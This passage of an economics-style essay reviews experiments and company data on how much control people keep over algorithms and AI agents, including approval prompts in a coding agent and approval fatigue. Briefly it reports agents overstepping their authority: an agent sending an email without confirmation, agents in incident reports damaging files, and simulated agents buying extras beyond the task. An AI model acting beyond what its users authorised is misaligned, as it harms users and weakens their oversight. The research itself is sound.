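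### Adjustment or explanation

People might object to a model because they cannot see how it works, in which case an explanation could replace the right to change its output. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested the two remedies together in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the 280 who passed the attention checks. Participants predicted how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, from the weather, the time and the type of day. Hourly hires averaged 190 bikes, and participants knew the model was off by about 80. As in the earlier experiments, some had to take its forecasts unchanged or not at all, some could move them by up to 50 bikes and some could change them freely. About half also saw graphs of how the model used each factor, such as temperature or wind speed.

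The right to adjust raised the share of people who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. The graphs made little difference, since 63.9% of people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. These figures exclude the group with free adjustment, whose members always saw the forecasts and had no choice to make. The right to adjust did not appear to improve forecast accuracy more for people who saw the graphs than for people who did not.

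Only 180 people faced the choice, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of transparency. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 18. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before making any forecasts, and the graphs described the model in general. An AI agent that explains why it prefers a particular hotel may be more persuasive.

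Participants who had to use the model unchanged or not at all were off by 128 bikes on average, compared with 110 for those allowed limited adjustment and 100 for those allowed free adjustment. The first two averages include people who refused the model. If those who used it unchanged were off by 80, those who refused it must have been off by about 180. If people who refused it in the limited-adjustment group did equally badly, those who adjusted it were off by about 85. By this estimate, compared with using the model unchanged, limited adjustment increased the average error by 5 bikes, free adjustment by 20 and refusing the model by 100.

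Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its forecasts. Their results are a reason not to treat every adjustment as a mistake, although some of them may have been lucky, since each made only 20 forecasts.

### Overriding a pricing algorithm

A forecaster's mistakes affect only her own pay, but in business a rival may exploit whatever an algorithm does, which gives people a practical reason to stay in charge. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Two sellers offered the same product to 60 simulated customers, who would pay at most 4. Each round, both sellers named a whole-number price. The cheaper seller served all the customers, and if the prices were equal, the two shared them. After every round there was a 95% chance of another, so a match between the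 same two sellers could last many rounds. Everyone played five matches, each against a new rival.

The algorithm had learned to price by competing with other algorithms in simulations. It starts by charging 4. If the rival undercuts it, it charges 1 until both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, then returns to 4. Two sellers who both use it therefore keep the price at 4 like a cartel, and each earns 120 per round.

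One group of 100 participants set all their own prices. Another 100 could choose at the start of each match to let the algorithm set their prices, but could not take back control until the match ended. The last 100 could ask for its advice instead, and override the suggested price in any round. On average, 53% let the algorithm set their prices and 83% took the advice.

| | No algorithm | Full delegation on offer | Advice on offer |
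|---|---|---|---|
| Used the algorithm, first match | – | 70% | 86% |
| Used the algorithm, last match | – | 47% | 77% |
| Average market price, first match | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, last match | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |
| Average profit per seller and round, last match | 94 | 82 | 67 |

The profits in the table follow from the prices, because the two sellers together earn 60 times the market price, or an average of 30 times that price each. In the last match, participants who could override the algorithm earned about 15 (18%) less per round than those who could only delegate fully. Participants without an algorithm earned the most, because they gradually learned to keep prices high.

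Advice led to low prices because people often rejected it. Depending on the match, they overrode 21% to 50% of the suggestions to charge 4 and 32% to 43% of the suggestions to charge 1. Both kinds of override cost participants money. Charging less than 4 started a price war, and charging more than 1 during a price war prolonged it, because the algorithm did not propose returning to 4 until both sellers had reached 1. After a price war ended, participants ignored 63% of the algorithm's first proposals to return to 4.

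Because of these overrides, the 83% figure overstates how much people relied on the algorithm. In the last match, 77% of participants used the algorithm for advice. Over all five matches, participants followed between 50% and 79% of its suggestions. If the same range applied in the last match, the algorithm determined between 39% and 61% of all prices, compared with 47% under full delegation. The right to override attracted many more users but may not have increased the algorithm's influence.

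Every customer bought the product anyway, so the money the sellers lost went to customers through lower prices. A competition authority would welcome this, although the participants who overrode the algorithm did not do so to protect customers from a cartel.

Refusing to delegate might have been a sensible precaution. Before each match, participants saw what sellers had earned in an earlier experiment, in which the researcher had decided who used the algorithm:

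| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses the algorithm | 2,120 | 1,190 |
| Seller does not | 1,577 | 1,313 |

By these figures, a seller loses 123 by delegating if her rival does not, and gains 543 if he does. She can therefore expect to gain by delegating if she thinks there is more than an 18% chance that he will too. After each match, participants in the full-delegation group guessed how likely it was that their rival had used the algorithm. The average guess was 81% when he had and 38% when he had not. Although they made these guesses with hindsight, few people seem to have been pessimistic enough about their rival delegating to justify refusing to delegate themselves.

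They may have wanted to beat their rivals, though. When a rival had delegated, some participants undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next round to end the price war, and then undercut it again. This earns them 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, while the rival averages 15. Matching the algorithm's price of 4 would earn them 120 per round. Participants used this tactic in 44 of the 127 matches between a person and the algorithm. Normann and colleagues conclude that they were willing to lose money to come out ahead of their rivals. Anyone who had faced this tactic, or expected to, had good reason to want an override.

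### Adviser, coach or delegate

A conversational AI agent can offer more kinds of help than a pricing rule. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds in a bargaining game, using the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for each. The 243 participants played online in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour, and most colours were worth different amounts to different players. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two each accepted or declined. After nine turns, players kept whatever value they had gained.

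Each group played three games in random order, one with each kind of help:

- The adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The coach waited until the player had drafted a move and then commented on it.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it.

Players decided on every turn whether to use the help at all. Afterwards they said which kind they would prefer if they played again.

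| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Used it when proposing a swap | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Share of the possible gains that groups achieved | 54.3% | 56.3% | 62.1% |

The remaining 21% wanted no help. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved 53.7% of the possible gains, so only the delegate brought a sizeable improvement. Its advantage of 8.4 percentage points over those groups is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.03) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

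Taken at face value, the results show that groups with the adviser gained about 13% less than groups with the delegate, or roughly 60 cents per player on an average bonus of $4.50. A player who prefers the adviser doesn't necessarily give up 60 cents to keep control, although Zhu and colleagues speak of a control premium. In the games with the delegate, players who never let it make a proposal gained slightly more than those who did. Much of the benefit may have come from the better offers that other players' delegates made, which a player could receive while keeping control. Alternatively, the players who never let the delegate make a proposal may have been better bargainers.

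Players also had little chance to learn which kind of help earned the most. Nobody had told them how good the AI was, and they stated their preference in a survey with no money at stake. When they played, the adviser and the delegate were much closer in popularity than in the survey.

Time pressure may explain part of the adviser's poor result. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took about 10 seconds to respond. Players using the adviser or the coach then had to read the response and act on it in the remaining time, whereas the delegate acted immediately. Still, players did interfere with good suggestions. They changed 29% of the offers the adviser drafted, more often making the swap smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, 70% left their own proposal unchanged, and 96% kept their original decision on whether to accept someone else's offer.

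Control was only one of the reasons players gave for their choices. Zhu and colleagues had a language model sort the written answers into categories. The most common reason for choosing the adviser or the coach was that it helped them play well. Players who chose the delegate mostly wanted less work, and one wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision." Those who wanted no help mainly mentioned control and trust. Zhu and colleagues write in their discussion that people who preferred the adviser overwhelmingly gave full control as their main motive, but this does not match their own classification.

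Overconfidence does not seem to explain why a fifth of the players refused all help. Before the games, those who refused had rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 5 on average, lower than any of the groups that wanted an AI.

### Whether a token amount is enough

Only the test-score experiments show that people will settle for very little control. In 2025, participants could add or subtract 50 bikes, a substantial adjustment at more than a quarter of average demand. The pricing experiment offered either an unlimited override or none, so it didn't test whether people would accept a small amount of control.

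People may care less about approving every action than about being able to step in when they want to. In the bargaining game, a player who used the delegate could not veto its move but could take over on the next turn. The adviser also gave her a veto, which raised use only from 49% to 55% of proposals. In the pricing experiment, people who delegated were bound for a whole match unless they had the right to override, which raised use from 53% to 83%. The games differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but if the pattern holds, a traveller might not need to confirm each booking, provided she could stop the agent halfway through. How users respond to approval prompts in real products is a better test.

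A limited right to adjust a model persuades only some people to use it. In the online forecasting experiments, about half the participants accepted the model with no control, and between a quarter and a third rejected it even when they could adjust it. That right mattered to the remaining 20% to 25%. A company that adds such a feature to its agent might expect to persuade a similar minority, although the experiments used a statistical model for a 20-minute task and did not involve letting it spend participants' money.

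### A taste for control or distrust

None of these experiments measured d, the value of deciding for its own sake. Participants never paid for control as such, and the researchers did not work out what each person expected to gain from it. The results therefore don't separate participants who wanted to correct the model because they distrusted it from those who trusted it but liked to have a say.

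The pricing experiment is the least informative on this point. People lose nothing by receiving advice they can ignore, so even someone who doesn't care about control should accept it. The override also had a practical use against a rival who undercut the algorithm. In the bargaining game, the researchers grouped control and trust together when they sorted players' reasons, so their count doesn't separate players who like to decide from those who think the AI is unreliable. Players who trusted AI more before the game used it more, which suggests that distrust played some part.

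The two-point adjustment comes closest to separating the motives, because it is almost useless for correcting errors. People who seriously distrusted the model should have found it little better than no adjustment. But having some control may make people more willing to accept the model because they trust it more. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had adjusted the model did rate it more highly relative to themselves. In the first two, however, the researchers found no notable differences in how accurate people thought the model was. Some participants may also have disliked the all-or-nothing choice and taken any compromise on offer, without valuing control much.

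A small change to the experiment would help separate distrust of the model from the value people place on deciding for themselves. The bonus could fall by 2 cents for each point of error, and participants could be charged for the right to move a forecast by up to two points. Correcting the model's mistakes could then add at most 4 cents to the bonus per forecast, however bad a participant thought the model was. If she paid 10 cents for that right, distrust could explain at most 4 cents of the price.

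Letting people adjust an algorithm's output makes them more willing to use it, but may do little for effective oversight. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants who could adjust a forecast were less likely to do so when its error was large than when it was small, and when they did adjust, they tended to make smaller changes to the worst forecasts. They had no feedback to learn from and knew little about American students, so they could not easily tell which forecasts were bad. A traveller who has never been to Lisbon is in much the same position when she has to approve a hotel her agent has chosen there.

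## What users of a coding agent approve, reject and stop checking

Participants in the experiments above dealt with an algorithm for a few hours at most and had little to lose. Programmers now use AI agents every day for work they care about, and the software records what they approve and refuse. The best-documented case is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. It reads files, writes and edits code, and runs commands on the programmer's computer.

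Before an action that needs permission, the agent pauses and shows an approval prompt, which names the action and waits for the programmer to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, describes the settings that determine how often this happens:

| Setting | What the user still approves |
|---|---|
| Manual | Most file edits, commands and network access |
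| Accept edits | Most commands and network access, but not edits in the project folder |
| Plan | The agent's plan, before it changes any code |
| Auto | Very little, because a second AI model reviews actions in her place |
| Bypass | Almost nothing |

She can also write rules that let particular commands run without a prompt, or answer a prompt with "don't ask again". New users started in manual mode until August 2026, when Anthropic changed the default. The company's figures below predate that change.

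### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

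Anthropic takes this as a change in how people supervise the agent. A beginner who approves every action can refuse a bad one, whereas someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt. But the two methods would have to differ drastically to explain the whole rise. If people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve actions themselves and at another when they don't, those rates would have to be about 1% and 21%:

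beginners: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that wide is possible, but experienced users also attempt harder tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could raise the interruption rate. Some interruptions also have little to do with supervision. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

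The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so the most experienced users, who had reached 750 sessions by February, had averaged about five a day. People who use the agent that heavily may have been more willing than most, from the start, to let it run.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using public logs of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. After about 46% of prompts, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. This was about as common when the agent had written practically all the code as when the users had written it themselves. These developers were early adopters, but their logs suggest that people who leave all the writing to an agent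 still tell it what to change.

### Plans and single steps

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

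The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still saw. Users in bypass mode hardly contribute to it, so users let through an even larger share of all the agent's actions. A high approval rate also doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive programmer would approve 97 out of 100 actions if 97 were harmless.

The contrast with plans seems to be only weak evidence that programmers care about aims and leave the steps to the agent. A rejected plan is often just a request for changes, because the button for rejecting one reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to alter. People also usually turn on plan mode themselves, presumably when they expect to have something to discuss.

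A plan also settles many matters at once. Suppose it contains 16 decisions, and the programmer has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a single prompt. If her objections are independent of one another, the chance that she objects to at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

Anthropic does not report how many decisions a typical plan contains, but 16 is plausible. The whole gap could then arise even if programmers cared no more about a decision in a plan than about a single command.

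### Three explanations

Let c be the cost of answering a prompt, including the programmer's time and the break in her concentration. Being asked is then worth

B + d − c

to her, where B is the damage she expects to prevent by checking and d is again the value of deciding for its own sake. Three explanations of the figures differ in what they assume about d:

| Explanation | d for plans | d for steps | If prompts became quicker to answer |
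|---|---|---|---|
| Users value control over aims, not steps | Positive | About zero | Few more users would keep them |
| Users never valued the prompts | About zero | About zero | Few more users would keep them |
| Interruptions cost too much | Positive | Positive, but too small to cover the cost | Many more users would keep them |

If the second explanation is right, people answered prompts because manual mode was the default, and sent plans back because the plans were wrong.

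Suppose a programmer's time is worth £60 an hour and she takes 15 seconds to read a prompt, so each prompt costs her 25p (c). Checking prevents 5p of damage on average, and she values having the decision at 10p (d). Each prompt therefore leaves her 10p worse off, or £20 over 200 prompts, so she switches them off. A colleague who places no value on having the decision does the same, and Anthropic's figures would not distinguish between them. If reading a prompt took only six seconds, c would fall to 10p, and the first programmer would keep the prompts while her colleague would still switch them off. Anthropic could run this test by giving a random group of users prompts that are quicker to answer.

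That test would not separate the first two explanations, which differ only in what they predict about plans. To separate them, a researcher would have to charge the programmer for the right to approve plans she already knew she would accept. The lottery experiment similarly charged people to choose between equally good lotteries.

### Who decides what to build

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the important decisions in about 400,000 sessions and judge who had made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This further supports the idea that people want control over aims, but even someone who gets no pleasure from deciding has to tell an agent what she wants, because the agent has no other way to get that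 information. We would expect the same split if B were large for aims and small for steps, whatever the value of d.

Programmers' own accounts are similar. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 79% of whom used Claude Code. Their main reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command, though misunderstandings may be more common than risky commands.

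Different explanations may also apply to different people. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy respondents gave the agent in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. People also differed in the lottery experiment, where some paid to choose and others paid to avoid choosing. An average approval rate may therefore describe few users.

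### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with answering many prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that an agent loses its speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others approved requests without reading them because they had a deadline. Salerno and colleagues warn companies not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want.

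Anthropic measured the loss of attention directly in a coding study for which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Tiredness may explain only part of the decline, because someone who has just seen 50 harmless commands has reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

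*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents. In 80 of them, users had approved everything in advance because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A programmer who cannot tell what she is approving has formal authority but little real control, so if she values real control, she loses little by giving up the formal authority.

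Fatigue fits the third explanation well, but it does not rule out the second, because people who never cared about approving steps would find the prompts just as tiresome. What programmers ask for in place of prompts is better evidence of a real preference. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of its actions or a way to undo them. One respondent wanted to "decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without supervising every action. Such limits also protect against damage, so even this respondent may have had a d of zero.

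### Wanting to be asked

Some people choose to receive permission prompts, which suggests that they value them. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. In Anthropic's February study, even the most experienced users ran more than half of their sessions without full automatic approval, though some may never have changed the default or may have had to follow an employer's rules.

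People showed a much stronger preference for being asked in an experiment with few prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 35 wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of them.

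These participants had reason to want to decide for themselves even if they did not enjoy deciding. A spending rule would have to cover both an airport ride they requested and a lounge pass they did not, so it makes sense to decide on each purchase as it comes up. They also faced only about 11 prompts each and had no other work to interrupt. Their choices fit the idea that programmers would accept prompts more readily if there were fewer of them, but programmers might also care less about a command than about their money or messages.

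Participants who kept the right to decide did not use it very strictly. The group that had to approve every action let through 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, and the people who had written rules approved 67% of such actions when the agent asked. Some may have been glad of extras such as the lounge pass, so not every approval was a mistake. All the groups, including the one that blocked the least, reported feeling highly in control.

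Wu and colleagues found a similar gap among programmers, between how closely they review an agent's code and how closely they review its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. They may do this because an approval prompt holds up the work until they answer, whereas they can read finished code at any time. They may also care about the code but not about how the agent produced it. The survey does not separate these motives.

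### Regret over an email

Most steps in programming are easy to undo. Sending an email is not, and it drew strong objections in a study of students using an agent for everyday tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can search files, write documents and send messages. After each task, the students rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, on scales from 1 to 5.

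| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without first showing it to the user, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning the user regrets that the agent did more than she would have authorised, even though it made no error. This differs from regret in the authority game, where a principal learns that she missed a better option.

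One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have waited, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." People who care only about aims should not object when an agent carries out a step they requested. Their reaction seems to depend on whether the step is final and whether other people see it. The course submission had higher stakes than the email but produced no such reaction, probably because the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it.

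However, the student's reason for wanting a preview is instrumental, since she might have improved the email. The students also rated the agent's success lowest on the email task, at 3.70, so some of their discomfort may have been about something other than authority. They would probably have been less troubled by an email they had already read and approved.

All the students did the tasks in the same order, with a test account and an agent that happened to send emails without a preview. They gave ratings but did not pay for a confirmation step. They were new to such agents and sent only one email. Someone who sends 50 emails a day through an agent might object strongly to the first unreviewed message and then switch the previews off, as many programmers have done with approval prompts.

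### Company data and missing prices

Most of the figures on approval come from Anthropic, which used the August ones to argue for changing its default. Outsiders cannot check the 97% or the 39%, and the public logs are not a substitute because they come from developers who volunteered to share their sessions. Even complete data would cover only people who chose to use a coding agent. Programmers who dislike delegating may not have installed one, so the figures probably understate how much control programmers in general would want to keep.

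The manual default also makes the trend over time hard to interpret. New users who wanted no prompts had to find the setting first, so some of the rise from 20% to 40% may reflect people learning about the settings rather than wanting less control. If new users had started without prompts, some might have turned them on.

The figures do not yield a control premium, let alone a value for d, because no user paid for a prompt or received a discount for giving one up, and Anthropic did not measure what each person expected to gain by checking. The figures also come from coding, where people can test the result before relying on it. Anthropic expects that users may give up step-by-step approval more slowly where checking is harder. An agent that books a trip to Lisbon might need only three or four approvals, one of them for a non-refundable hotel. The traveller would save little time by skipping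 them and could lose the price of the room, so she may well keep prompts that a programmer would switch off.

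## Which tasks people hand over, and how fast

In most areas of life outside programming, including travel, money and health, the main evidence on what people would hand over is still what they tell researchers. People give up nothing by saying they would delegate a task, so we can't estimate d from these answers. The answers do suggest where people do and don't want agents. The lottery results help estimate how many people would accept an agent that does a task better or faster than they could.

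### What people say they would delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey described 45 tasks, five from each of nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task per area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, from none (0) to all (4), if it could do the whole task. Participants also said how much they would pay for the service.

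| Area | How much AI should do (0 to 4) | Median payment, once | Median payment, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 | $5 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 | $5 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 | $5 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 | $5 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 | $2 |

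People disagreed within each area too. In 17.0% of answers about personal finance, people said the AI should do everything, and in 18.7% they said it should do nothing. The general population may be less willing to delegate, since 62% of these respondents had a positive attitude to AI.

The question closest to d asked how worried people were that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the task. Those who worried more wanted slightly less automation. After adjusting for other answers, people who were extremely worried wanted about 0.3 points less on the five-step scale than people who were not at all worried. The gap between people who did not trust the agent at all and those who trusted it completely was about 1.9 points. Worry about privacy made no measurable difference.

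This comparison probably understates how much people care about deciding, because Wheeler and colleagues also adjusted for how far respondents wanted the AI to take the lead. Someone who likes to decide would want it to lead less, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect. But fulfilment can come from more than deciding. A keen cook might hate to give up cooking but not mind who picks the recipe.

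Nor can d be inferred from the stated payments. The most a person should pay for an agent is the value of its better results and the time it saves, minus d. If she would pay at most $5, the agent's benefits might be worth $5 to her with d at zero, or $30 with d at $25. The payments were also hypothetical, and one respondent offered $200,000.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final decision. One respondent wanted it to find free times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of the 2,156 classifiable descriptions explicitly mentioned approving, choosing or overriding, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or take an action. The true share who want the final decision is probably higher, because the researchers asked only how the AI should do the task, and many people may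 assume that an agent will ask before spending their money. The researchers also did not ask this of people who wanted the AI to do none of the task, some of whom may have cared most about deciding.

### What workers want automated

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers how much they wanted full automation of 844 tasks from their own occupations. Workers' average rating was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of the tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. Workers who were at least moderately in favour most often said that automation would free their time for more valuable work.

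Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). Enjoyment accounts for only about 8% of the variation between tasks in how keen workers were to automate them.

For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. For about a quarter, workers thought less was necessary than the experts did. The survey asked how much collaboration would be needed "to complete this task effectively", so workers who wanted more involvement may have expected the AI to do badly on its own, rather than wished for control. That expectation is a judgement about B, the instrumental benefit of keeping the decision.

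The workers' spoken comments also suggest that distrust was the more common worry. When Shao and colleagues asked the workers how they imagined using AI at work, 28.0% expressed some concern. Of these, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, and 16.3% mentioned its lack of human qualities, a category that includes the wish to keep making decisions. At most about 5% of all workers raised that wish as one of their main concerns, though nobody asked them about it directly.

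Workers' desire for automation is also a poor guide to how much they use AI. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the winter of 2024–25, though some of these occupations may employ few people.

### Control against better results

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) had people weigh control against results. In each of three experiments, about 210 participants compared an algorithm with a human expert and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). They randomly varied whether each delegate could be expected to produce good or poor results, and whether it left the participant the final say or acted without asking. The table shows how far an advantage in results or in control moved people towards the algorithm.

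| | Better results | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing part of one's income (imagined) | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Investing £1 (real) | 2.0 points | No significant effect |
| Finding a date (imagined) | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

In the investing experiments, good results meant an expected return of 21% and poor results a return of 3%. In the dating experiment, good results meant a match that was 95% accurate and poor results a match that was 75% accurate.

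The experiment with real money is the most informative about what people would give up. Control had no detectable effect in it, even though participants with the final say could call off the investment and keep their £1. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a half-point effect about a third of the time, so control may have mattered a little.

The gap in returns was also very wide, at 18% of the stake. In the lottery experiment, people who wanted to choose gave up 14% on average, so most participants should have taken the higher return whoever had the final say. Control could determine the choice only for the roughly one quarter of participants whose two delegates promised the same return but only one offered them the final say. Averaging over all participants therefore makes control look less important than it would be in a choice between two equally good agents.

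Control mattered more than accuracy in dating, but this may not be because people value deciding for its own sake. People can tell at once when a proposed date does not appeal to them, but few can pick shares better than an investment fund. The final say is therefore more useful in dating, and B could account for much of the difference.

### A rule for delegating

The motives discussed so far fit into a simple rule. A person delegates a task if

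g + t − f > d

where g is how much better the agent's result is than her own, t is the value of the time she saves and f is the agent's fee. The agent's £12 advantage in the opening example might consist of a trip that is £2 better and an evening worth £15, minus a fee of £5.

To apply the rule to a whole population, suppose people fall into three groups, with proportions and average values of d from the lottery experiment. For 27% of people, d is −9% of the money at stake; for 19%, it is zero; and for the other 54%, it is 14%. The table also expresses the agent's net gain, the left-hand side of the rule, as a share of the stake.

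| Net gain | Who delegates | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Below −9% | Nobody | 0% |
| Between −9% and 0% | People who would pay not to choose | 27% |
| Between 0% and 14% | Also people who do not mind either way | 46% |
| Above 14% | Everyone | 100% |

When an agent offers a net gain of 5%, 46% of people hand the task to it. The share is the same at a gain of 10% and rises to 100% at 15%.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. People differ within each group, so the share would rise gradually instead of jumping at 14%. The median participant in the lottery experiment would pay only about 0.9% of the lottery's value to choose. About half of people should therefore already hand over the decision for a net gain of 1%, while a small minority would still keep it at gains well above 14%.

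People also act on the gain they expect, which may differ from the real one. If an agent offers a net gain of 5% but people underestimate that gain by ten percentage points, they expect to lose 5% by using it. Only the 27% who would accept a loss to avoid choosing will then delegate. Showing people the real gain would raise the share who delegate from 27% to 46% without any change in d.

### What would change the prediction

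Which tasks people hand over depends heavily on whether d grows with the stakes, as it seemed to in the Zurich delegation game. At 14% of the price, keeping control of a £600 trip would be worth £84, so the 54% who like to choose would book for themselves rather than delegate for a net gain of £12. If d instead stayed at about 14p, the amount such people gave up on a £1 lottery, it would hardly matter, because 14p is worth about half a minute to someone who values her time at £15 an hour.

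The time an agent saves usually grows more slowly than the price of the purchase. Suppose an agent saves £10 worth of time on a £60 dinner and £15 worth on a £600 trip, with no fee and equally good results. The gain is 17% of the price for the dinner, enough for everyone in the illustration to delegate it, but 2.5% for the trip. If d is proportional to the stakes, people will tend to delegate small purchases first and keep making the large ones themselves. No experiment has tested this at prices close to £600.

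People may also feel differently about an agent than about the human delegate in the lottery experiment. If they feel about an agent as participants did about a coin, d is −9% for 31% of people, zero for 22% and 11% for 47%. At a net gain of 5%, 53% of people would then delegate instead of 46%. If they mind delegating to a machine twice as much as to a person, as the Japanese results might suggest, 46% would still delegate at that gain, but everyone would do so only if the gain were more than 28%.

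An agent can also take over thousands of small decisions at once. Someone who lets it do her grocery shopping gives up perhaps 500 choices a year, worth £3 each. If d is 14% of the stake, the total is £210 whether she considers the items one by one or the whole £1,500. But if d is a fixed 10p for each decision she notices giving up, giving up 500 decisions separately costs her £50, while giving one general permission costs her 10p. Agents that ask for broad permission would then spread faster than agents that ask about every item, even if both made the same choices.

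Habit probably also leads people to hand more to agents. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, by 0.16 points after adjusting for trust and other differences, but they may have tried it because they already liked the idea. Programmers also approve more automatically as they gain experience, but their d may not have fallen, because a good record with an agent raises the g they expect.

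Control might become more valuable as people have less of it. Suppose a woman makes ten purchases a month, and the agent's net gain on each is £1.75. While she still makes all ten herself, she values control over each one at £1. Each purchase she hands over raises the value she puts on controlling the next by 50p. She delegates the first two, where she values control at £1 and £1.50, and keeps the other eight because she values control over the next at £2, which is more than the agent's gain. If the value had stayed at £1, she would have delegated all ten. The experiments cannot show which assumption is more realistic, because participants faced one decision at a time and did not lose most of their others. Delegating could also have the opposite effect if, as Mill warned, judgement weakens without use. If she gets worse at shopping, the agent's advantage grows and she has more reason to delegate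 the rest.

### Muse and Dots

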